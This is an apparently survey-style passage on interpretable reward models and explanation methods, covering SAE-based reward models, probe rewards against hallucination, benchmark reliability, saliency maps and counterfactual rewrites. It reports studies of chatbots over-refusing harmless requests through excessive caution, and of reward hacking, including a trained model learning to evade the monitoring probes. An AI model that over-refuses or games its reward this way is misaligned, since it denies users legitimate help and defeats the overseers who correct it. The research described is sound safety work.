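The reward depends only on the active features, so the itemised score is faithful by construction. The feature labels are less reliable because preference training changed the layers below the SAE, which now receives different hidden states from the ones it learned to reconstruct. The researchers labelled the features after this training, so the labels describe the finished model. But they don't report whether the SAE could still reconstruct the changed hidden states, and a feature that had a single clear meaning before the training may have lost it.

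In the published examples, the feature labels do not always match the passages behind them. The weights look sensible, with a positive weight for "calculations and programming" and a negative one for "harmful actions and advice". But "ethical considerations" activates both on a warning against asking for sensitive information by email and on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The passages for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases, and the same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". These problems may be side effects of labelling whole contexts from their last sentence, but someone who read only the labels would misjudge what increases the reward.

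The researchers compared SARM with other reward models on RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | Score |
|---|---|
| SARM, from the lower half of an 8-billion-parameter model | 73.6 |
| Same, with an SAE trained on every token | 71.5 |
| Same, with a randomly initialised layer instead of the SAE encoder | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model | 71.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 72.3 |

The researchers conclude that a readable reward need not be less accurate. The drop to 68.4 shows that the trained SAE helped, and that the extra parameters alone can't explain SARM's result. However, the researchers took the ordinary reward models' scores from a public leaderboard, and the table has no version of SARM with a normal reward head directly on the same half of the language model, so it is unclear how much the SAE raises or lowers accuracy compared with leaving it out. SARM beat Skywork-Llama-8B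 overall, as well as on maths and on questions with several equally good answers, but scored lower on factuality (68.5 against 69.7) and safety (91.3 against 94.2). The newer Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 86.5, well ahead of all the models in the table.

In a smaller SARM, cutting the number of active features from 144 to 48 lowered the score only from 62.5 to 62.0. A much shorter itemised score may therefore be almost as accurate, though the researchers didn't test whether it was easier to read.

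They also used the safety questions in RM-Bench to find the feature most specific to safe answers, and multiplied its weight by a constant. Then they scored the answers in RewardBench 2. The rewards of good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the rewards of all other answers, including bad answers to safety questions, hardly changed.

Some of this follows from the arithmetic, since raising a positive weight must raise the reward of any answer in which the feature is active. The feature was also mostly inactive elsewhere, which is more informative. Because the feature came from a different dataset, this is modest evidence that its meaning transfers to new questions. The researchers show the effect as shifted distributions for a single feature, and don't report whether the edited model chose better answers more often or how a chatbot trained on it would behave.

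### Selecting the features that track preference

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing SAE and leaves the language model unchanged. It scores each feature by how much more often the feature is active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. For example, a feature that is active in 40% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones scores 0.3. The method selects the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest.

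SparseRM then measures how far the original hidden state points along each of these 256 directions and feeds the results into a small neural network that computes the reward. Only this network needs training, so SparseRM trains less than 1% as many parameters as an ordinary reward model. But the network can combine its inputs in complicated ways, so a person could read which directions it uses but could no longer break the reward into a separate contribution from each.

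Liu and colleagues tested what the small network should receive as input, using Gemma 2 9B. These are accuracies at picking the preferred answer:

| Input | Safety | Hostile prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Directions of the selected features | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

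The selected directions are almost as accurate as the whole hidden state, but random directions do nearly as well, with a gap of 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features. The activations in the last row were no better overall than random directions, which is a problem for readability because these activations are what researchers label and what SARM adds up. Liu and colleagues suggest that the activations leave out too much because so few are active in any one answer.

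Their best evidence of transfer comes from using the reward models on new text. They had Gemma generate pairs of answers, one intended to be good and the other bad. They discarded pairs in which the reward model scored the supposedly good answer lower, then trained Gemma on the rest. When the reward model used the selected directions, the trained Gemma scored 79.9% on safety, 60.4% on hostile prompts and 65.2% on truthfulness. When it used the whole hidden state, the scores were 78.7%, 59.5% and 64.9%.

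Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more stable when the text changes. They found that training answers and generated answers looked more alike along these directions than in the full hidden state, which supports their explanation, although the gains are small and reported without error bars. Their main experiments don't change the influence of individual features, so SparseRM is stronger evidence that a reward model can be lightweight than that it can be edited.

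### Reconstructing the reward behind a trained model

Outsiders often have access to a chatbot but not to the reward model used to train it. The IR³ method (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward from the chatbot's behaviour, then breaks that reward into separate features. It needs answers from the chatbot and from the version of the same language model from before reward training.

The method adapts maximum-entropy IRL. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn reward without moving too far from the original model. Under that arrangement, the ideal trained model makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward:

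P(trained) ∝ P(original) · exp(R/β)

R = β log[P(trained) / P(original)] + a constant for each prompt

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. Suppose the original model writes a certain refusal 2% of the time and the trained model writes it 8% of the time. With β = 1, that refusal must have a reward about 1.39 higher than an answer whose probability stayed the same.

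IR³ never computes these probabilities. Its reward network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the original, all to the same prompt, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer:

P(answer i is from the trained model) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

An SAE then reconstructs the network's last hidden state before the reward head, and each feature's contribution is calculated as in the invented example above. The SAE's loss has an extra term that penalises any difference between the rewards computed from the original and reconstructed hidden states.

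Beigi and colleagues tested the first stage with five known reward models. The reconstructed reward agreed with the real one on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs of answers. The rank correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they write in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 throughout. They also trained a new model on each reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the original chatbot between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

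The behaviour matches well, but Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make the reconstructed reward the true one. They aim only for a reward that explains how training changed the model. IR³'s itemised score is also an approximation, unlike SARM's, because the network disagrees with the real reward on about one pair in seven and the SAE then approximates the network.

To find reward hacking, IR³ needs a set of answers that people have already identified as hacked. It compares each feature's average contribution on these answers with its usual contribution:

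hacking index = (average on hacked answers − usual average) / usual standard deviation

Suppose length adds an average of 0.6 to the reward of hacked answers and usually adds 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its index is 4. Citing a source adds an average of 1.2 to the reward of hacked answers and usually adds 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its index is 0.25. IR³ flags features that have an index above 2 and raise the reward of hacked answers, so it would flag length but not citing a source, even though citing a source adds twice as much to the reward of those answers.

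For overlong answers, IR³ flagged 22 features. GPT-4o's labels for them fell into four groups, such as needless caveats and repetition. For excessive caution, it flagged 19, including set phrases for refusing and general hedging. Beigi and colleagues then used the total contribution of the flagged features to detect hacked answers. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random hacked answer scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5:

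| Kind of hacking | Flagged features | Original reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test with a known true reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Overlong answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The rules were specific to each kind of hacking. The features added only 0.09 where a simple rule worked fairly well, as it did for overlong answers.

Beigi and colleagues retrained the cautious chatbot with a reward that subtracted the flagged features' contributions. It then refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, compared with 14.5% under the best rival method. Its refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This result is more impressive than SARM's shift in reward because an edit based on the features' labels changed the chatbot's behaviour as predicted.

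However, the rival methods had no information about which features caused the hacking, whereas IR³ had roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples to learn from. Needing these examples also limits its transfer to new kinds of hacking. Beigi and colleagues say their method is less useful for kinds nobody has anticipated, and they had separate examples for each kind they tested. But the reconstruction stage worked about equally well with three different base models.

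### Using internal features as the reward

Researchers can also skip the separate reward model and train a chatbot with rewards taken directly from a language model's hidden states. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims a model presents as fact. Checking such claims with a large language model and web search is expensive. A smaller model's hidden states may already indicate whether a claim is doubtful, even when its written answers don't reliably do so.

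The features here don't come from an SAE. They come from probes, small classifiers that read a concept from hidden states after training on labelled examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels. The system uses them as follows:

- One probe finds factual claims in the chatbot's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
- The chatbot sees each suspicious claim again and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it.
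- A further probe estimates whether the retraction or correction deals with the problem. Its estimate, multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, is the reward.

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B in this way and report that it hallucinated 58% less than the original model. To get this result, they chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction and inserted the corrections while the model was still writing. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 come from the trained model making fewer false claims even without help, 35 from inserted corrections making it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 from the corrections resolving some false claims.

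Training on the new reward accounts for only part of this improvement. When Prasad and colleagues stopped inserting corrections into answers as the model generated them, the reduction fell to 31%. The untrained model achieved a similar reduction with the probes and inserted corrections. In the full system, 85% of the claims that the probes flagged during generation were false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims.

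The strongest argument for the method is its low cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also chose corrections better than Gemma did when it rated its own attempts, with a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher when there were 256 attempts to choose from.

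These probes are readable in a limited sense. "This correction probably resolves the false claim" is easy to understand, but a probe doesn't show the reasons for its estimate. The evidence that the probes transfer is also limited. Probes trained on the original model's hidden states worked equally well on the trained model's, so there is no need to keep both models in memory. But Prasad and colleagues tested them on the kind of long factual question used in training. They propose using the method against flattery but haven't yet tried it.

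### When "good reasoning" means "finished"

A feature's label can be plausible but wrong about what the feature tracks. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning by training an SAE on a language model's hidden states for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. They then selected the features that best distinguished the two groups.

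The groups separated cleanly on these features, with a silhouette score of 0.79 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.005 on all 16,384 features together. One of the selected features responded to mathematical symbols, and another to words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", so they could easily be mistaken for reasoning features.

Nagilla and colleagues then tried to separate high-reward from low-reward attempts without using hidden states. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases reached an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out attempts. Using only an attempt's length, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it put a final answer in a box gave an AUC of 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of high-reward attempts and 69% of low-reward ones, and the typical high-reward attempt was more than twice as long. Much of what looked like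 good reasoning was therefore the presence of a complete solution.

The features can still be useful, since an attempt without a final answer can hardly be correct. But a "good reasoning" feature that tracks completeness would not transfer to a new set of problems where every attempt is complete, because it would no longer distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

The study is small and has its own weaknesses. Nagilla and colleagues ran each experiment once and trained the SAE for only 500 steps. The AUC was 0.70 ± 0.20. A ready-made SAE that had not been trained on the selected attempts did not separate the groups at all, so the clean separation came from fitting this particular data rather than from a general property of SAEs. Still, the word-counting classifier is easy enough to run alongside any study of reward features, and a label such as "ethical considerations" would be more convincing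 if a list of polite phrases could not predict the same activations.

### Random baselines and unreliable measures

Researchers also have trouble telling a good SAE from a bad one, because nobody knows a language model's true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests. He repeated tests with different random seeds, tracked scores as SAEs trained, and used artificial data with 16,384 known features to compare some measures' scores with the truth.

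Spurious correlation removal, one of the measures that failed, matters directly for reward models because a developer would switch off features in much the same way to remove length from a reward. The test starts with a classifier trained on data in which two traits always go together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the SAE features linked to the unwanted trait. On the artificial data, a perfect list of features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When researchers switched off 500 features, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64.

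Sparse probing, which tests how well a few SAE features can identify a concept, was more reliable. On the artificial data, its scores generally rose with the true quality of the SAE, but even its best version, which uses 113 datasets, had difficulty distinguishing similar SAEs. Scores for automatic labels were stable from run to run, but Chanin couldn't check whether they were accurate, because artificial features have no meaning that a label could describe.

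Chanin also summarises earlier work that raises more basic doubts about SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that random features match trained SAEs on automatic labelling, probing and editing tests. Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary logistic regression on the hidden states identifies concepts better than SAE features do.

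Each of these objections has a reasonable reply. Trained features did better than random ones in both SARM and SparseRM, though only slightly in SparseRM, so trained SAEs do seem to capture something about preferences. If some of the tests are as poor as Chanin found, a tie between trained and random features on them is weak evidence about either. This second reply is weaker for probing, which passed most of Chanin's checks.

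SARM's itemised score is still faithful when its features change between seeds, because each trained model's reward is the sum of the features that model learned. But a developer who trained SARM twice might get two rather different explanations of similar rewards. Marks and colleagues had already responded to this problem by training two SAEs of different sizes on each model and keeping only the features that appeared in both. We can't tell from the accuracy figures for SARM or SparseRM whether their labelled features would pass this check.

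Kantamneni and colleagues' result mostly affects the choice of tool. For a developer who wants to measure truthfulness and has labelled examples, a probe like those of Prasad and colleagues is probably better. An SAE is more useful for finding a quality that nobody thought to label, such as the needless caveats in IR³, though someone still had to supply the hacked answers in that study.

### When training changes what a feature measures

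A feature may track truth accurately until researchers use it to train a chatbot. The chatbot could then learn to produce whatever activates the feature, whether or not its claims are true, which is a form of reward hacking. Researchers would also lose the feature as a tool for monitoring the chatbot.

Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the chatbot's text, but training never changes it. The chatbot therefore can't raise its reward by changing its internal activity unless its text also changes. The additional scores for legibility and relevance lower the reward for strange text.

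Their results suggest this worked. Gemini's grading showed that the share of successful corrections rose during training. The trained model also made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply learned to say less. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so a mistake it made in both roles could go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. They trained for only 360 steps and acknowledge that further training might teach the model to evade the probes.

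A chatbot can still exploit a feature with a misleading label when the component that reads features is frozen. SARM's "ethical considerations" feature has a positive weight and activates on an offer to answer further questions. A chatbot trained with SARM might gain a little reward by ending every answer with that offer, and the itemised score would list the gain under "ethical considerations".

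## Explaining a reward model after it has been trained

Post hoc methods explain a reward model after it has been trained. Some, such as sparse autoencoders and probes, analyze the model's hidden states. Others change the model's input and measure how the score changes. These methods work for almost any reward network, but they don't change the network, so its features improve only if someone uses the explanation to correct the reward or its training data.

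### Which inputs move the score

A saliency map marks the inputs to which a score is most sensitive. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the change in reward per small change in each input:

saliency of input i = |∂R / ∂xᵢ|

For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights. The coffee robot that learned to favour detours had a weight of −3 on path shortness, so its map would give that feature a saliency of 3. A robot with a weight of +3 would produce the same map, because the absolute value discards the sign. For images, researchers often use an occlusion map instead. They blur one patch at a time and record how much the reward changes.

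*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied both kinds of map to rewards learned by neural networks. To make learning easy, the networks were trained directly on the true reward instead of on demonstrations or choices, but they still relied on surprising shortcuts.

In a small gridworld, a goal block appeared in one of two corners, and the agent earned 1 for covering it. The network received an image from before each step and one from after it. The true reward depends on both, because the program finds the goal in the earlier image and checks in the later one whether the agent covers it. The saliency map was strong only on the later image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave 0 whenever a goal was visible after the step and 1 whenever none was, since the agent hides the goal on arrival. They tested this with handmade images:

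| Image after the step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, one of them just reached | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, one of them just reached | 1 | Clearly negative |

The map suggested where to look, but the researchers needed the handmade images to find out what the network was computing.

Michaud and colleagues then trained agents in a new gridworld with a goal in both corners. The learned reward's outputs were badly wrong there, but the agent trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching one goal left the other visible, so the agent received about 0 instead of 1. It received slightly less than 0 everywhere else, so reaching a goal still earned the most reward. They point out that the same reward would fail completely if the new environment contained an object that removed all the goals, because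 the agent would head for that object.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the occlusion map pointed to the score display. The network could predict the reward by noticing that the displayed score had changed, without learning anything about the game. In Breakout, the map pointed to the ball, because that game updates its display one step too late to give the reward away. Hiding the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier and left the Breakout reward unchanged. The researchers also trained agents with and without the display and measured the true reward they obtained:

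| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Relative to the true reward, the Seaquest reward did better with the score hidden, although the maps gave reason to expect that hiding it would hurt the Seaquest reward far more than the Breakout one. The figures have no error bars, so the improvement may be chance, but they show no sign of the expected large drop.

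Michaud and colleagues explain that a saliency map treats every change in output as equally important, whereas an agent's behaviour depends only on how its options compare. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes every output but not the best behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change two outputs by only a hundredth each, yet lead the agent to a different state. The maps therefore flag many harmless changes along with the serious ones. The researchers also warn that a map showing no problems could give false confidence, because a fault may not show up in it.

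### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) use the fact that potential shaping changes a reward function's values but not its optimal policy. Every reward function therefore has many equivalents, some much easier to interpret than others. Their method adds the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward and looks for the potential Φ that minimises the average absolute value of the results. This favours rewards that are zero on most steps. An alternative version favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The method needs only the reward for each step, so it can be used however the original network works.

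In an invented example, a corridor has four squares, with a door at the left end and the user's desk at the right. At each step the coffee robot can stay where it is or move one square, and γ is 0.9. These are its learned rewards before and after preprocessing:

| Square | Stay | Move right | Move left | Stay, after | Move right, after | Move left, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (door) | −0.1 | 8 | – | 0.9 | 0 | – |
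| 2 | −2 | 7 | −11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 7 | −12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (desk) | −3 | – | −13 | 1 | – | 0 |

The original rewards look sensible for a robot that should deliver coffee. Moving towards the desk gives a reward of 7 or 8, moving away gives −11 or lower, and standing still gives a small negative reward. Preprocessing assigns potentials of −10, −20, −30 and −40 to the four squares. The reward for the first step to the right becomes 8 + 0.9 × (−20) − (−10) = 0. The average size of the rewards falls from 6.61 to 0.29, the lowest possible here with any choice of potentials.

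The simplified table makes a fault easy to see. The robot earns 1 for reaching the desk or staying there, as it should, but it also earns 0.9 for standing at the door. Waiting at the door forever is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9, while walking to the desk and staying there is worth only 8.1 because the reward comes later, so the robot would never leave the door. The original table contains the same fault, but few people would spot it there.

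Jenner and Gleave tested the method on 10-by-10 gridworlds. They took two simple rewards, one for reaching a goal square and one that also favoured a particular path, and disguised each with three kinds of shaping, including random potentials. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original every time. It worked much less well on learned rewards. Those learned from preferences still looked very noisy afterwards, although the goal square tended to stand out a little more. Those learned with AIRL differed even more from the true reward, and no potential could remove the difference.

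Jenner and Gleave also tried mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Preprocessing made the learned rewards clearly simpler, but some noise remained. Because preprocessing had removed simple shaping from the true reward exactly, apart from a constant, they conclude that this noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. A plot that is still noisy after preprocessing is therefore a useful warning of possible errors, though it doesn't show which feature is at fault.

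The researchers judged the plots by eye and did not test whether other people found the simplified ones easier to understand. They also point out that some equivalent rewards are harder to learn from than others. An agent trained on the original reward might therefore never find the best behaviour, and could act differently from what a reader would expect from the simplified plot.

### Comparing two versions of a behaviour

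Plotting the reward for every possible step is practical in a small gridworld but not in an environment as complex as a kitchen. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead shows a person two short stretches of behaviour that diverge from the same starting state, with the average reward for each. In its example, a car that drives straight on receives 4, and a car that swerves towards the other lane receives 2. A viewer might conclude that the reward penalises swerving or that it penalises being near the other lane, and would need to see another pair to tell which.

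How much a viewer learns depends on which pairs she sees. The researchers took six criteria from earlier work on counterfactual explanations and adapted them to behaviour:

| Criterion | Which pairs score highly |
|---|---|
| Validity | The average rewards of the two stretches differ a lot |
| Proximity | The two stretches have similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | The pair differs from earlier pairs in length, in starting time and in whether the alternative is better or worse |
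| State importance | The stretches start where the agent strongly favours some actions over others |
| Realisticness | The alternative earns a high reward compared with the original, so a trained agent might plausibly do it |
| Sparsity | Both stretches are short |

The method scales each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up with adjustable weights. The criteria often conflict. A large difference in reward, for instance, usually takes longer or less similar stretches. (The printed formula for state importance is the entropy of the agent's choices, which is highest where the agent is undecided. The description calls for the opposite sign.)

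One algorithm looks for good pairs by running a tree search over possible continuations. A faster one makes the agent deviate for three steps and then lets it continue as usual. Wehner and colleagues compared both with random pairs. They used an AIRL reward for a gridworld in which an agent rescues seven people from a burning building and can also use a fire extinguisher.

In place of a human viewer, the researchers trained a neural network on 800 pairs, each described by 46 handwritten features such as the number of people saved. The network then predicted the average reward of stretches it had not seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so they explained at most about 36% of the variation. The network learned the most from pairs generated by the tree search and far less from random pairs. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with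 5 for the faster algorithm. Validity had the largest effect on how much the network learned.

A correlation of 0.60 is modest for a network that was given the relevant features and more examples than most people would be willing to study. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was itself noisy and often scored similar situations differently. If so, no set of examples would have made it easy to predict. They studied only one reward in one environment. The network gained little from short examples, but people might gain more because they can keep only a few differences in mind at once.

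### Rewriting a chatbot's answers

Researchers can also explain the reward models of chatbots by comparing altered inputs. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts with two answers to a prompt, one of which the reward model prefers. For each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness or clarity, GPT-4o marks the relevant words in an answer. It then rewrites the answer around those words to make the preferred answer worse or the rejected one better.

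A rewritten answer that reverses the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. In one of the paper's examples, a student asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its reward but doesn't reverse the preference, while making it encourage cheating does reverse it. In this comparison, harmlessness therefore affected the reward model's preference more than helpfulness did.

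The researchers tested how often each method could find a reversal for both answers in a pair. A method that finds none reveals little about what decides the comparison.

| Answers taken from | Attribute-based rewrites | Random rewrites by GPT-4o | Polyjuice, an older rewriting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness data | 69% | 22% | 26% |
| Helpfulness data | 80% | 21% | 13% |
| HelpSteer2, with much longer answers | 33% | 4% | – |

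The other methods mostly failed to improve the rejected answer enough, which is unsurprising because they were not given a direction in which to change it. The attribute-based rewrites also stayed closer to the original meaning.

The share of comparisons in which changing an attribute can reverse a reward model's preference shows how sensitive the model is to that attribute. Jiang and colleagues could partly check this measure because only one of their three reward models had been trained on the harmlessness data. On that data, making a good answer more harmful was among the changes most likely to reverse that model's preference, and its pattern of sensitivities differed from the other two models' patterns.

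The rewrites also revealed faults in that model. It correctly gave a higher reward to a refusal to help someone bet on dog fights than to a bad answer. But the refusal's reward rose when GPT-4o made the wording disrespectful or added false information, and the bad answer's reward rose when GPT-4o added details about spotting a winning dog. Two much larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters each, also preferred some disrespectful rewrites.

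In another example, two reward models preferred an answer that declined to identify the owner of a phone number. The model without harmlessness training reversed its preference when the answer became less assertive or less relevant, so that preference can't have been based mainly on privacy. The other model reversed its preference only when the answer became less sensitive or less informative. The two models would have had equal accuracy on the original pair.

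The attribute names may be misleading. When GPT-4o makes an answer less helpful, it may also make it shorter, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher would appear to reward helpfulness. A rewrite that changes only the length would be a sensible control. The method is also limited by its fixed list of 15 attributes.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer to describe in ordinary language what appears to raise or lower a reward model's score, rather than relying on a fixed list. To test each description, the method rewrites answers and checks whether the reward model's scores change as described. It then uses the results to train the explainer to produce descriptions that pass this test.

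Jiang et al. left to future work the question of whether such explanations could improve a reward model. He et al. use their explanations to identify likely biases, then fine-tune the reward model on training data built to counteract them. They report that the fine-tuned model did better on tests of reward hacking. This goes beyond finding a bad feature to weakening it, but better resistance to hacking is not yet evidence that the reward works on new kinds of task.

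### When a tester rejects the explanation

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) had already made explanation part of learning for agents with named features. Its example is a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people walking dogs but never include a dog on its own. The car could have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for every object, including leaves. All four rewards fit the data.

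Their framework, REVEALE, works as follows:

1. The agent learns from ranked behaviours how probable each candidate reward is, and picks the most probable one.
2. A tester chooses situations from the training data. For each one, the agent gives its reward and the influence of each feature.
3. The tester accepts or rejects each explanation. If she rejects it, she can supply the correct one or compare it with an explanation from another candidate reward and pick the better of the two.
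4. The agent rules out the rewards that conflict with her answers, picks the most probable one left and returns to step 2 until every explanation passes.

The tester sees an ordinary scene with a person and a dog, notices that "dog" has almost no influence, and objects. She doesn't have to think of a scene with a dog on its own. An explanation of a familiar scene can expose a mistake that would only affect behaviour in an unfamiliar one.

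For a linear reward, Mahmud and colleagues show that each comparison between two random explanations halves the set of candidate rewards on average, so ten comparisons leave about 0.1% of it. Real explanations are not random, so progress may be slower. A single correct explanation from the tester would be enough to identify the reward, because the gradient of a linear reward is its list of weights, but a tester who could write down that list would hardly need the agent to learn it. If the explanations are saliency maps, even a perfect one doesn't show whether each weight is positive or negative, so with five features it could fit up to 32 different rewards.

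The researchers tested REVEALE in five simulated domains. In each one, the training data hid something that mattered in the test:

| Domain | What the training data hid |
|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Water was always in the same places, so the agent could confuse water with location |
| DogWalk | Dogs always came with people |
| LavaLand | Lava never appeared |
| AVNav (route planning) | Roads with good mobile reception also had bad accident records |
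| CoinRush | Coins and enemies always had the same colours |

The next table gives the average true reward in the test environments when the tester only compared explanations. LIME explains a score by fitting a simple linear model to nearby situations.

| Domain | Rankings only | With gradients | With saliency maps | With LIME | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
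| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

With gradients, the agents came close to the best possible result in every domain except route planning. More rankings of behaviour could not have achieved this. For linear rewards, accuracy stopped improving at 128 ranked behaviours, and 64 comparisons between explanations were enough to reach the best accuracy. The neural-network rewards in the last two domains needed 1,024 ranked behaviours and 256 comparisons.

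In DogWalk, saliency maps correctly marked dogs as important but couldn't show whether the car should seek or avoid them, and the agent performed far worse than with no explanations. The averages also leave out some poor results. In CoinRush, the worst agent trained with gradients scored 17.7, and in DogWalk, agents ran into risks about 11% of the time even with gradients or LIME.

These results link readable features to transfer more directly than most studies of post-hoc explanation, because feedback on explanations was the only addition and the patterns in the training data did not hold in the test environments. But Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants, and they assume in their proofs that the tester's answers are always right. A real tester might approve a plausible list of influences too quickly.

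### Features that are missing from the explanation

The tester in LavaLand could object to the weight on lava only because the agent already had an input for lava, even though that input was zero throughout training. The coffee robot from the training office had no laptop feature. Its user could reject "short path: −3", but the robot could only offer her other weights on cup angle and path length. REVEALE could show her that none of these was right, but she would need a method such as ALGAE or FLEX to add the missing feature.

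A reward network that works from camera images has no separate input for the laptop, which is somewhere in the pixels. An occlusion map can show that the network's score depends on that part of the image, but not whether the network responds to the laptop, its colour or the left end of the desk. Michaud and colleagues could interpret their Seaquest map because the game's score display is easy to recognise. To find out what the network responds to here, the user would have to move the laptop, or put a book in its place, and compare the network's scores.

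A repaired reward model needs the same kind of test. If a developer finds that her model rewards disrespectful refusals, she can add comparisons in which the polite refusal wins. The retrained model might then reward respect in general, or it might only penalize the particular insults that GPT-4o put into the examples. To find out, she could request rewrites that are rude in ways absent from the training data and check whether the reward still falls.

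## Whether people understand the features and can act on them

Mahmud and colleagues assumed a tester who reads every explanation correctly. A real user of the coffee robot might glance at a list of features, find it sensible and miss the mistake in it, or notice the mistake but not know how to teach the robot better. A few experiments have tested whether people can spot such mistakes and correct them, nearly all using short lists of named features.

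### Four tests of understanding

Sanneman and Shah's 2021 proposal separates explanations that present features and weights from those that present behaviour. It also suggests four ways to find out what a person has learned from either kind:

- Free description: she describes the reward in her own words.
- Picking the features: she chooses the ones that affect the reward from a longer list.
- Predicting preferences: she says which of two behaviours the reward ranks higher.
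- Demonstrating the best behaviour: she shows what would earn the most reward.

An explanation can contain the answers to some of these tests. People who have just read a list of features can pick them out again, and those who have just watched the robot's best route can repeat it in the same room. A fair comparison therefore needs tests of both features and behaviour, preferably including some in new rooms. The proposal covers only linear rewards, which are fully defined by their features and weights. With a deep network, researchers could still ask people to predict preferences, but they would have no short list of weights for checking the other answers.

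Sanneman later developed four measures of how closely a person's reward matches an agent's and tried them out on people. Her thesis's division between agreement on features and agreement on behaviour comes from a factor analysis of the results, a statistical method that looks for measures that rise and fall together. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use one measure of each kind:

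feature ranking = |W(person) ∩ W(robot)| ÷ |W(person) ∪ W(robot)|

best demonstration = 1 − [R(best) − R(person's)] ÷ [R(best) − R(worst)]

W is a set of statements such as "the laptop has a larger weight than the cup", one for each pair of features. R is the robot's reward for the best possible route, the person's route or the worst possible route. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

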